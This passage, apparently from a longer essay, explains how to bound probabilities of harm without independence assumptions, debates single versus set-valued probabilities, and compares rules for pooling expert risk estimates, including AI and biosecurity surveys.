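$$P(A\text{ or }B)=a+b-P(A\text{ and }B).$$

The left-hand side is at most 1, so P(A and B) is at least a + b − 1, and it is also at least 0. Putting these limits back into the same equation gives the limits for "or":

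$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\le P(A\text{ and }B)\le\min(a,b),$$
$$\max(a,b)\le P(A\text{ or }B)\le\min(1,\,a+b).$$

These are the *Fréchet bounds*. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can tighten them without information about dependence, which makes them a case of natural extension. The probability of "and" reaches its upper limit exactly when the less likely event happens only together with the other.

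Suppose the water plant has two safeguards against an overdose, an automatic valve and an alarm that calls the operator, and each fails with probability at most 0.01. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability at most 0.0001. If the engineers know nothing about dependence, the bound is 0.01, the same as for one safeguard. Adding eight more safeguards of the same quality would not lower that bound. The plant's tolerable level is 0.001, so the engineers can show that the two safeguards are good enough if the failures are known to be independent, but not if they know nothing about dependence.

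Dalrymple and colleagues use a calculation that assumes independence to illustrate how engineering analysis can give stronger bounds than testing alone. If two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Their examples are a car that detects objects with several kinds of sensor and a group of models that screens inputs for malicious ones. They state that the failures must be independent, but this is doubtful in both examples. Fog can blind a camera and a laser scanner together, and models trained on similar data may miss the same attack. The bound that Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute for AI agents does not assume independence.

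A small departure from independence is enough to matter. If r is the correlation between the two failures (scoring each as 1 if it happens and 0 if not), then

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=ab+r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

With a and b both at 0.01, a correlation of 0.1 raises the probability that both safeguards fail from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, which is over the plant's limit. Correlation has little effect on "or", since the probability that at least one safeguard fails is 0.0199 under independence and at most 0.02 under any dependence.

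### A pressure tank

A *fault tree* breaks the failure of a system down into combinations of component failures. Ferson and colleagues work through one from a 1981 handbook that Vesely and others wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A pump fills a tank with air. When the tank is full, a pressure switch should stop the pump, and if it doesn't, a timer should shut the system down after 60 seconds of pumping. The tank ruptures if

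- the tank itself is defective (probability 5×10⁻⁶), or
- the relay that powers the pump fails (3×10⁻⁵), or
- the pressure switch fails (10⁻⁴) *and* so does at least one part of the backup: the start switch (3×10⁻⁵), a second relay (3×10⁻⁵) or the timer (10⁻⁴).

One can work up the tree with either set of rules:

| Event | If independent | Upper bound with no assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Backup fails | 1.6×10⁻⁴ | 1.6×10⁻⁴ |
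| Pressure switch and backup both fail | 1.6×10⁻⁸ | 1.0×10⁻⁴ |
| That, or the pump relay fails | 3.0×10⁻⁵ | 1.3×10⁻⁴ |
| That, or the tank is defective | 3.5×10⁻⁵ | 1.35×10⁻⁴ |

The probability of a rupture is almost four times higher without the assumption, and nearly all of the increase comes from the single "and". The lower bound is 3×10⁻⁵ because a rupture is at least as likely as a failure of the pump relay.

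Ferson and colleagues then add some knowledge about dependence, including a correlation of 0.15 between the pressure switch and the backup, and the result falls back to about 3.5×10⁻⁵. They conclude that dependence has little effect in this case, but that conclusion depends on how correlation is defined. Their coefficient belongs to a particular *copula*, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. For events this rare, it makes joint failure only about 12 per cent more likely than under independence. An ordinary correlation of 0.15, put into the formula above, makes joint failure more than a thousand times as likely as under independence. The upper bound for a rupture then becomes about 5.2×10⁻⁵, and an auditor who sees only the number 0.15 cannot tell which figure is right.

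### The Sandia storage tanks

In 2014 Sandia gave several teams the same problem about a fictional company that owns 450 tanks of pressurised liquid, one of which has exceeded a safety specification in a test. The company wants to know whether the tanks can stay in service while it orders replacements. The probability that the stress in a tank's wall exceeds the strength of the metal must be below 0.001. The teams had data from six tanks, and measurements of the metal's strength at ten places on one of them.

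Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues (2016), in *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem*, represented random variation by distributions and most gaps in knowledge by intervals. They drew 50 combinations of values from the intervals and ran 200 random simulations for each. The outer edges of the resulting 50 cumulative curves for stress formed a box, which they widened to allow for numerical error and for the mismatch between simulations and experiments. They assumed that strength was normally distributed, with a mean between 44,204 and 45,000 pounds per square inch. The probability of failure was between 0 and 0.0034, so they judged the tanks unsafe.

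The upper figure also depends on how stress and strength are related. It is the level at which the two worst-case curves cross: some stress s exists that the load exceeds with probability 0.0034 and that the strength falls below with the same probability. That equals the probability of failure if the highest stresses always fall on the weakest metal. To drop this assumption, note that stress X can exceed strength Y only if X is above s or Y is at most s, whatever s we choose. Therefore

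$$P(X>Y)\le\min_s\big[P(X>s)+P(Y\le s)\big].$$

For the fitted curves that Choudhary and colleagues publish, this bound is about 0.006. If stress and strength were independent, the same two curves would give about 0.0002, and the tanks would pass. Whether the tanks pass therefore depends on an assumption about dependence as well as on the boxes. Choudhary and colleagues do not claim that their total uncertainty is a guaranteed bound, and they emphasize how much depends on the scarce strength data.

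The inequality is a special case of a general method for sums and differences. Kolmogorov first asked how far the distribution of a sum can vary when only the distributions of its parts are fixed. Financial risk managers face the same question when they add up losses, and *Extended Convolution Bounds on the Fréchet Problem* (2025) develops bounds for this use.

Seven teams answered the challenge. Sandia National Laboratories' *A Case Study in V&V and Decision Support* reports that their predicted probabilities of failure differed significantly, although all had the same data. NASA set its own challenge because its missions have very little data and its modelling standards require analysts to estimate uncertainty and describe how they obtained the estimate.

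### Distributions that nobody believes in

People often object that these boxes contain absurd distributions. For example, the bound of 1/3 for chlorine comes from a distribution in which the concentration is always exactly 1 or exactly 4. NASA calls such a box *free* because it contains every distribution between its edges, whereas a *distributional* box contains only members of a chosen family. Restricting the box to one family removes the absurd cases, but the engineers must then justify their choice of family, and the table above shows how much the answer can depend on it.

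Some distributions in a free box contradict the information used to build it. The lower curve for a range of 1 to 5 and a mean of 2 is a distribution in the box, but its own mean is 2 + ln 4, or about 3.39. Ferson and colleagues acknowledge that not every distribution inside the edges fits the stated facts. This doesn't matter if the question is about a single level, because some distribution with a mean of 2 reaches the bound of 1/3. But anyone who used the box alone to bound the average concentration would report 3.39, although the engineers know the average is 2. Recording the mean along with the box prevents this error.

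*Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling* (2011) shows that a joint box for several quantities is in general only an outer approximation of what the separate judgments imply. The error is on the safe side, as it is when adding separate bounds for overdose and underdose.

### Variables that appear twice

Bounds also become too wide when the same event appears more than once in a formula. Suppose harm requires a power cut C and the failure of pump A or pump B, and each of these three events has probability at most 0.01. Applied to "(A and C) or (B and C)", the Fréchet rules give at most 0.01 for each bracket and 0.02 for the whole. Applied to the equivalent formula "C and (A or B)", they give at most 0.01. The first bound is higher because it doesn't account for both brackets containing the same power cut.

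Rearranging the formula so that each event appears only once removes the excess. When that is impossible, Ferson and colleagues recommend splitting each uncertain input into small intervals, calculating a result for every combination and taking the full range of the results. This range narrows towards the exact one as the intervals get smaller. Finding the tightest bounds for an arbitrary fault tree is NP-hard, but a safe, possibly loose bound takes only about 4n calculations for n uncertain inputs.

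### Using what is known about dependence

Even without repeated variables, bounds can grow loose in a large tree. Williamson replied that the looseness shows how much an analyst assumes by using independence to get a single number. That is fair, but a plant's operators still have to decide whether to run it, and partial knowledge can help them do so.

Knowing only the direction of the dependence is sometimes enough to lower the upper bound. If the failure of one safeguard never makes the failure of the other more likely, the joint probability is at most ab, its value under independence. But safeguards more often share a supplier, a maintenance crew or a power source, and so tend to fail together. Knowing that they do raises the lower bound on the joint probability but leaves the upper bound unchanged.

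An analyst can also specify some relationships and leave others open. Iskandar (2026) does this in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* for an inspector who must decide how many animals in an imported herd to test for disease. In one scenario, the infection rate and the cost of an outbreak are independent, the test's two error rates are correlated, and the relationship between the two pairs is unknown. Iskandar divides each quantity into 20 slices, which gives a table of 400 by 400 unknown joint probabilities, then uses a linear program to find the table that makes a large loss most likely. Analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave narrower ranges of outcomes.

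For the two safeguards at the water plant, a limit on shared causes would do. If at most 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, and the rest are independent, the joint probability is at most

$$0.0005+0.0095^2\approx 0.0006,$$

which is within the tolerable level of 0.001. At 10 per cent it would be about 0.0011, and the plant would fail. The engineers can look for evidence about that percentage in maintenance records, by counting how often one fault has disabled both devices.

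## The case for a single probability of harm

The methods described so far all report the worst case over a set of distributions. A *precise Bayesian*, who holds that a rational person's beliefs always form a single probability distribution, would average over the models instead. If μ(p) is the probability that model p is the right one, the probability of harm is

$$p^*(H)=\sum_{p}\mu(p)\,p(H).$$

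For the dosing controller, whose sensor may read true, low or high, this works out as

$$p^*(H)=0.0002+0.0038\,\mu(\text{low})+0.0033\,\mu(\text{high}).$$

If each fault is given a probability of 5 per cent, the average probability of harm is about 0.00056, so the controller would meet the plant's limit of 0.001.

### What a set leaves out

In *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, Carr (2019) objects that a set of possible chances shows only which chances are ruled in or out, not how confident someone is in each. Engineers who think a faulty sensor very unlikely could publish the same set, and so the same upper probability of 0.004, as engineers who think it almost certain. Recording their confidence requires weights, and Carr argues that anyone who has the weights no longer needs the set.

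The engineers also don't have to defend the figure of 5 per cent to use the average. If they are sure that the probabilities of the two faults add up to less than 21 per cent, the average stays under 0.001 however that total is split between them. Averaging can work well in practice. In the exploding-bandit experiment of Bengio and colleagues, the posterior average did about as well as most of the guardrails that used a set.

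### Where the weights come from

The usual reply is that nobody can defend the weights, since the engineers would have used μ from the start if they had good grounds for it.

Spreading the probability evenly doesn't solve this. Suppose the engineers know only that the rate of harm lies between 0.0002 and 0.004 per run. If they spread their probability evenly over that range, the average is 0.0021 and the controller fails. But they could equally well describe their knowledge by saying that harm occurs once in every 250 to 5,000 runs. Spreading the probability evenly over *that* range gives an average rate of

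$$\frac{1}{4750}\int_{250}^{5000}\frac{dy}{y}=\frac{\ln 20}{4750}\approx 0.00063,$$

and the controller passes. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, turns this old puzzle into an argument for sets. Someone with no opinion about a quantity should have no opinion about its reciprocal either, but no single distribution can be even over both. The set of all distributions over the range gives an upper probability of 0.004 under either description.

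Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, requires rational beliefs to avoid sure losses, respond to relevant evidence, and not depend on irrelevant details of how someone presents a problem. Bradley finds that sets of distributions meet these demands better than single distributions do. Very wide sets have difficulty responding to evidence, and some never narrow however much data comes in, but Bradley argues that a large class of sets avoids this problem.

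The philosopher James M. Joyce has a different complaint, which Carr quotes. If a coin's bias is unknown and we spread probability evenly over every possible bias, the probability of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is exactly 17/101, slightly more than 1/6. Anyone who holds this distribution should therefore prefer a bet on fewer than 17 heads to the same bet on rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts that evidence about an unknown coin could support a preference based on so small a difference.

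Carr answers that people can hold a probability without being sure that it is the right one. Someone may use 17/101 and still doubt that the evidence supports it. This is a fair defence of precise beliefs, but it does not help the engineers choose μ. Carr acknowledges that the view does not settle which probability to adopt when the evidence is unclear.

Joyce also distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight, or amount. Suppose two teams both put the probability of harm on the next run at 0.001, but the first team's beta prior is worth two observations and the second's is worth 10,000. If the next run causes harm, the first team's probability rises to about 0.33 and the second's to only 0.0011. Precise Bayesians call this difference *resilience*, and they can fairly say that a full probability model contains it. But a verifier that publishes only "0.001" hides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia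 of Philosophy adds that resilience alone doesn't justify preferring a bet on a well-tested coin to one on an unknown coin, since the expected values are the same.

The obvious remedy is to publish the average along with the probabilities of harm calculated from other reasonable priors. These probabilities form a range, as in robust Bayesian analysis, and a precise Bayesian can accept the range as useful information. The remaining dispute is over which number to compare with the limit.

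### Two bets that earn 5 together

Precise Bayesians also argue that people who use sets make bad decisions. In Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a bookmaker offers two bets on H, one straight after the other. The bettor knows in advance that both are coming and learns nothing about H in between. Let x be the probability of H:

| | If H | If not H | Expected value | Range for x from 0.1 to 0.8 |
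|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25x | −5 to 12.5 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 | 25x − 10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Anyone with a single probability x for H will take at least one bet, because A is worth taking if x is below 0.6 and B if x is above 0.4. Someone whose probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 finds each bet good under some distributions and bad under others. Many decision rules for sets let that person decline A and then B, giving up the certain gain of 5 from taking both. Elga considers this plainly irrational but admits he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees.

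Elga then rejects several repairs. The bettor could act as if the probability were 0.45, the middle of the range, but then evidence too vague to determine a probability would determine an exact price for a bet. The bettor could drop some distributions from the set after declining A, but declining a bet is not evidence about H. Or the bettor could treat the two choices as one plan, so that anyone who declines A must take B. Elga compares a bettor who has declined A with someone who is offered only B. Both have the same beliefs and stand to win or lose the same money on B, so it is hard to see why only one should have to take it.

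Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness* defends a rule that escapes the argument, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. A bettor who follows this rule can predict their own response to B. If they accept A, they will also accept B, because the two bets together guarantee 5, while A alone has a lowest expected value of −5. If they decline A, they will also decline B, whose lowest expected value is −7.5. The first choice is therefore between 5 and nothing, so the bettor takes both bets. Elga (2012) concedes the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*.

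Chandler generalises the reply. The value of accepting A depends on what the bettor will later do about B, and Elga's calculation leaves this out. But Chandler finds that the reply doesn't rescue the most permissive rules, which still allow a bettor to decline both. Levi accepts that result, and so do the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they point out that if Elga's argument worked, a parallel one would show that any two goods are comparable.

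Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, argues that looking ahead is unrealistic. A person whose probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 might pay 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if H is true, and refuse the same offer five minutes later for no particular reason. This person can't predict how they will respond to B. Mahtani thinks only the replies based on plans or sequences remain viable, and that Elga's objections to them still need an answer.

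This argument works well for people but less well for verifiers, because a program that applies a fixed rule can calculate its own later answers. A verifier can still make mistakes if it examines requests one at a time. Suppose the engineers propose two changes to the controller, one that helps if the sensor reads low and does harm if it reads high, and another that does the opposite. A verifier that judges each change separately by its worst case may reject both, even if together they are an improvement in every case. It avoids this mistake by judging the two changes together.

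### Paying not to know

Elga notes in the errata that the rule Sahlin and Weirich defend can require someone to pay to avoid relevant information. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White that shows how this can happen. Let X be a statement that Ann knows nothing about. Bob knows whether X is true. He takes a fair coin and writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side, and the other on the tails side. He covers the original markings and tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" on top.

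Before looking, Ann gave heads a probability of exactly 1/2. After seeing "X" on top, she knows the coin landed heads if and only if X is true. Her probability for X ranges from 0 to 1, so her probability for heads now does too. This widening, called *dilation*, would have been just as large if "not X" had landed on top.

Suppose Ann can buy, for 0.4, a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. Before she looks at the coin, the ticket has an expected profit of 0.1 under every distribution in her set. After she looks, its lowest expected profit is −0.4, so she will refuse it. If she can foresee this, then under the rule she should pay up to 0.1 to choose before looking. A verifier that used the rule could likewise prefer to decide before a test result arrived.

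White regards dilation as a sign that something is wrong with using sets of probabilities. Joyce replies that what Ann sees is relevant. If she were confident that X was true, seeing "X" on top would be good evidence of heads, and if she were confident that X was false, it would be good evidence of tails. Her probability for heads stays at 1/2 only if her probability for X is exactly 1/2, and she has no grounds for choosing that number. This explains why the range widens, but a rule that makes Ann pay not to look still seems a poor guide to action. Bradley and Steele argue that the usual result, that free information never hurts, partly holds for sets.

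In July 2026, Vasco Grilo endorsed Elga's conclusion in an Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Grilo uses the conclusion to dismiss an argument that relies on imprecise probabilities to show that impartial altruists never have grounds to prefer one action to another.

### Where the set stops

Sets are supposed to spare people from choosing an arbitrary number, but a range from 0.0002 to 0.004 contains two such numbers. An engineer who can't say why the probability of harm is 0.0021 rather than 0.0022 may find it just as hard to say why the upper limit is 0.004 rather than 0.0041. Carr considers three ways out:

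- Several different sets may be equally reasonable. But then several single distributions may be equally reasonable too, and the case for sets disappears.
- The set may contain everything that known chances don't exclude. But people hardly ever know the chances, so almost every range would run from 0 to 1.
- The edge may be blurred, with less weight on models near it. But then one can average over the weights, which gives a single probability again.

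Carr doesn't claim that these are the only options, but notes that Walley largely accepted the difficulty. A set meant to describe someone's beliefs completely requires distinctions as fine as a single distribution does.

A set of probabilities could itself be replaced by a more complex model, such as a set of sets or probabilities over probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore recommends using the simplest model that does what is needed. A single distribution is too simple to represent suspended judgment, but a set is usually enough.

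The boundary of the set of models matters more for an upper probability than for an average. Adding a model in which the sensor is dead and harm is certain raises the upper probability to 1, but barely changes an average that gives this model a weight of one in a million. This comparison favors precise Bayesians as long as they know that the weight is tiny. But a weight of 0.00045 would raise the average from 0.00056 to the plant's limit of 0.001, and few people can tell by judgment alone whether a probability is 0.0001 or 0.001.

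The engineers can also limit the weights without fixing them. Suppose they can defend a limit of 0.1 on the combined probability of a low or high reading, and a limit of 0.0001 on the probability of a dead sensor. The credal set then contains every weighting within these limits, and the upper probability of harm is about 0.0007. This answers Carr's complaint that sets leave out how plausible each model is. The engineers still have to choose the limits, so the arbitrariness remains, but a limit is easier to defend than an exact value.

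### Inspecting the sensors

If the weights have no limits, a precise Bayesian who gives each fault a 5 per cent probability lets the controller run, while someone who uses the upper probability keeps it off until there is evidence about the sensor.

Inspections could supply that evidence. Suppose the engineers examine other sensors of the same make and age, and every one reads true. The precise Bayesian now starts from a uniform prior over the possible states, and the other side uses Walley's model with s = 2, which adds two imaginary inspections and counts both as the worst fault. They need this many inspections before the controller meets the limit of 0.001:

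| States that the sensor may be in | Average with a uniform prior | Upper probability in Walley's model |
|---|---|---|
| True, low or high | 6 | 8 |
| True, low, high or dead | 1,255 | 2,498 |

With three states, two more inspections settle the disagreement. If a dead sensor is also possible, both sides need more than a thousand inspections, so averaging does not solve the shortage of data about rare disasters. In either case, the choice of prior can matter more than the choice between an average and a maximum, since the precise Bayesian who initially gave each of two faults a 5 per cent probability needed no inspections.

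Other findings could change the precise Bayesian's mind. If inspections found that three sensors in ten read low, the average would be about 0.0013, and both sides would refuse to run the controller. Scoring rules, which compare probabilities with what happened, could also reveal a poor record of past estimates, which would be a reason to distrust the 5 per cent estimate. The other side would have reason to accept it if the record on similar equipment were good. Neither the inspections nor the record would help much if the plant's sensor were a new design, because the engineers would first have to judge how well the evidence applied to it.

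## Combining expert judgments into one set

For a sensor of a new design, the plant has to rely on people's judgment, and several people will give several answers. Suppose five engineers each give a range for the probability of harm per run:

| Engineer | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
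| 5 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 |

The plant's limit is 0.001, so the rule for combining the ranges decides whether the controller may run:

| Rule | Combined upper probability | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.0040 | The most alarmed engineer |
| Intersection | None (0.0004 without engineer 5) | The least alarmed engineer |
| Average of the upper probabilities | 0.00136 | Everyone, though engineer 5 supplies more than half |
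| Median of the upper probabilities | 0.0008 | The engineer in the middle |
| Average weighted by past performance | Between 0.0004 and 0.0040 | Whoever did best on test questions |

The *convex hull* contains every distribution that any of the engineers allows, and all mixtures of those distributions. Its upper probability is engineer 5's figure of 0.004, and would stay the same if fifty more colleagues agreed with engineer 1. The equivalent rule for lower bounds takes the lowest expert value for each quantity. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* calls this a prudent way to pool judgments and notes that the result is coherent.

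The hull's bound also tends to rise with the size of the panel. If experts' figures scatter log-normally around a common median, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the highest of ten figures will typically be about 30 times the median, and the highest of a hundred about 300 times. The choice of experts therefore affects the width of the set.

The *intersection* keeps only the probabilities that every engineer allows. Engineer 5's lowest figure is above everyone else's highest, so the intersection is empty, which amounts to a sure loss. Without engineer 5, it runs from 0.0003 to 0.0004, a narrower range than any engineer gave. Narrowing the range this way is reasonable if each engineer's range is certain to contain the true probability. But if each of five engineers has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 77 per cent.

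Averaging the experts' bounds gives coherent results, but taking their medians may not. Suppose three engineers agree that an accident had exactly one of three causes, and each gives a different cause a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1. The median for every cause is 0.1. If a plant sold one ticket on each cause for 0.1, with each ticket paying 1 if its cause was the actual one, it would collect 0.3 and have to pay out 1.

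### The hull as common ground

The best philosophical argument for the hull comes from Levi, who distinguished agreement at the start of an inquiry from agreement at its end. Stewart and Ojea Quintana develop the idea in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*. People who disagree can begin by ruling out only what they all rule out, then use evidence to narrow the set. Averaging their opinions at the start would settle the dispute before anyone had investigated it.

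They also compare the hull with rules that return a single distribution. One common requirement is that the pooled probability of an event should depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. With at least three mutually exclusive events, weighted averages are the only single-distribution rules that meet this requirement. Another requirement is that pooling and then updating on shared evidence should give the same result as updating and then pooling. Weighted averages fail this second requirement unless one expert has all the weight.

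Suppose two experts give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 that a sensor is faulty, and a test then produces a result nine times as likely from a faulty sensor as from a sound one. If the experts update separately, they reach 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.70. If they average first, they start from 0.3 and reach 0.79. The convex hull of their probabilities runs from 0.5 to 0.9 after the test, whether it is formed before or after updating. In *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana extend this result to some other methods of updating.

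The decision theorist Robert Nau objected that a union of opinions can never shrink as more people join, although a larger group ought to be able to reach a more precise view. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that finding common ground is a different task from learning, and that a group should become more precise by gathering evidence. Their reply is more useful to a verifier that can wait for tests than to one that has to decide now, because the hull gives a careless guess as much influence on the bound as a careful study.

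Taking the hull also does not update the other experts' judgments on evidence that only one expert has. If only engineer 2 has seen a successful test of the sensor, engineer 2's range may fall, but engineer 5's figure still sets the bound. Stewart and Ojea Quintana regard this as correct, since what only one member knows is not common ground. In practice, the group can fix this by showing everyone the test before pooling.

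### Losing an independence that everyone accepts

Suppose two experts both believe that the failures of two safeguards, A and B, are independent, but disagree about how likely the failures are:

| | P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) | P(A) × P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Second expert | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Equal mixture | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Under the mixture, learning that A has failed raises the probability that B fails from 0.3 to about 0.43, because A's failure is evidence that the second expert is right. The hull includes this mixture, so it includes distributions in which the failures are dependent, even though both experts believe they are independent. Averaging the experts' probabilities can also introduce dependence. Among rules that produce a single distribution by pooling the experts' probabilities for each event separately, only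 those that adopt one expert's opinion outright always preserve independence.

The upper probability that both safeguards fail is 0.25 with or without the mixtures. Stewart and Ojea Quintana also prove that the convex hull keeps a property weaker than independence, so learning that B has failed leaves the range for A's probability of failure at 0.1 to 0.5. A verifier that needs full independence can use the experts' distributions without the mixtures. That set preserves independence and has every property that Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove for the hull.

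Leaving out the mixtures can change decisions, however. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 1992) examines Levi's rule, which permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Say two experts give an event probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the options are a ticket that pays 1 if it happens, a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't, and a certain 0.6. Each expert thinks one of the tickets is worth 0.9, so neither would choose the certain payment. Under the equal mixture, both tickets are worth 0.5 and the certain payment is best. Levi's rule therefore permits the certain payment if the set is the hull, but not if it contains only the two experts' distributions.

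The convex hull of the experts' distributions can also give too low a bound when the experts are wrong about different things. Suppose two experts agree that safeguards A and B fail independently. The first gives A a failure probability of 0.1 and B 0.5, and the second gives the reverse. Both put the probability of joint failure at 0.05, so every mixture does too, and the hull's upper probability is 0.05. But if the higher figure is right for each safeguard, the probability of joint failure is 0.25. If an expert may be right about one component and wrong about another, the verifier should pool the judgments on each component first, then combine the results using independence.

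### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Compromise becomes harder when people also disagree about how bad the harm would be. Suppose one manager thinks a run of the controller has a 0.1 probability of causing harm, and that the harm would cost 5 times what the run saves. Another manager puts the probability at 0.001 and the cost at 500 times the saving. Each expects to lose half of the saving to harm, so both want to run the controller. If they average their probabilities and their costs, they get 0.0505 and 252.5 times the saving. The expected loss is then almost 13 times the saving, which rules out the run they both want.

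Teddy Seidenfeld, Jay Kadane and Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that if two Bayesians differ in both probabilities and utilities, any compromise with a single probability and a single utility will overrule some preference they share, unless it adopts one person's position. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* extends the result to people for whom the value of a prize depends on what else happens, and shows that a compromise is possible only under very restrictive conditions.

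Levi responded that a compromise need not respect every shared preference. The example supports him, since the managers agree only because each makes a judgment that the other thinks is badly wrong. A verifier can avoid the problem by asking experts only for probabilities and using the safety specification to determine what counts as harm and how much each harm matters. Kyburg and Pittarelli show that if people agree on utilities and on which action is best, that action is also best under every mixture of their probabilities.

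### Weights from past performance

Equal weights are common in practice. Stewart and Ojea Quintana mention a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study that used them to estimate how often reactor accidents happen. Roger Cooke's *classical model* instead weights experts by their performance on a test. As *Expert Elicitation* explains, experts answer the questions of interest along with *calibration questions*, which come from their field and have known answers.

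For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If these are well judged, about 90 per cent of the true values will fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles, half of them on each side of the 50th. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with well-judged percentiles would do at least this badly by chance. An information score rewards narrow ranges, so experts cannot earn a large weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe how the two scores combine into a weight and warn that the method is demanding to carry out.

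Two experts might answer ten calibration questions with equally narrow ranges. For the first expert, one true value falls below the range, four fall in each of the two inner intervals and one falls above, which gives a calibration score of about 0.83. For the second, the corresponding counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, and the score is about 0.0018. The first expert therefore gets more than 99 per cent of the weight. If the first expert is engineer 5 and the second is engineer 1, the weighted upper probability is almost 0.004. If they are the other way round, it is about 0.0004. An alarmed expert can still control the bound, but only by scoring well on the calibration questions.

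Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one, but the scoring used the same questions that had set the performance weights, which favours them. The classical model also produces a single distribution rather than a set. A verifier that wants a set could use the questions to exclude experts who score badly, then take the hull of the remaining experts' distributions.

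Excluding experts who do badly on calibration questions may not narrow the set much for rare harms, because those questions cannot directly test a probability of one in a million. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial of whether AI models helped novices with laboratory work. They also asked for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The 75th percentile of the answers was 1 per cent for the whole panel and 0.725 per cent for the 15 people who had predicted the trial best.

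### What real panels would give

The panel in that biosecurity survey had 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate predictions). Their median probability for the outbreak was 0.3 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. The hull covers at least that range, so its upper probability is at least 1 per cent. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, a verifier would accept the risk if it used the median and reject it if it used the hull.

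In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) asked six subject experts and five superforecasters about epidemics started by lone attackers. Some participants' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges for the same quantity did not overlap, so their intersection would be empty. Righetti took the group's median for each percentile, which gave an annual probability between 0.01 and 1 per cent. About half of the participants therefore had a 95th percentile of 1 per cent or more.

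For AI risks more broadly, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The worst level included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. On average, participants gave a 21.5 per cent probability to harm at that level from AI systems with dangerous capabilities if nobody takes extra precautions.

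The published interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent describes the uncertainty of that average, not the range of opinion. But we can use it to work out roughly how far the experts disagreed. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so an interval of this width implies a standard deviation of between 14 and 31 percentage points. Nobody can answer below zero, and so much spread around an average of 21.5 requires some answers well above it. If *M* is the highest answer and *σ* the standard deviation, both in percentage points, then

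$$M \ge 21.5+\frac{\sigma^2}{21.5}.$$

The hull's upper probability is at least about 31 per cent with the smaller standard deviation and at least about 66 per cent with the larger. The choice between hull and average would matter little to a verifier here, because both figures are far above any limit a safety specification is likely to set. The choice of panel could matter more. Saeri and colleagues caution that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

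### Disagreements to settle before pooling

Experts sometimes disagree only because they answered different questions. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), seven experts estimated every task, and the researchers discarded data from two participants who had misread the question. If a verifier had included such answers in a hull, a misreading could have determined the bound. Saeri and colleagues note that their experts may have imagined different routes to catastrophe and, in the scenario where governments and companies take precautions, different precautions.

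Experts should also revise judgments that rest on outdated facts. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Anyone who answered 0.3 per cent because they assumed this was years away needed to revise the figure before a verifier used it.

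If experts understand the question in the same way, have seen the same evidence and still disagree, the set should be wide enough to include all their judgments. The procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) allows such disagreement to remain. Experts first answer alone and give their reasons, then discuss where they differ and answer again, without having to agree or change their answers.

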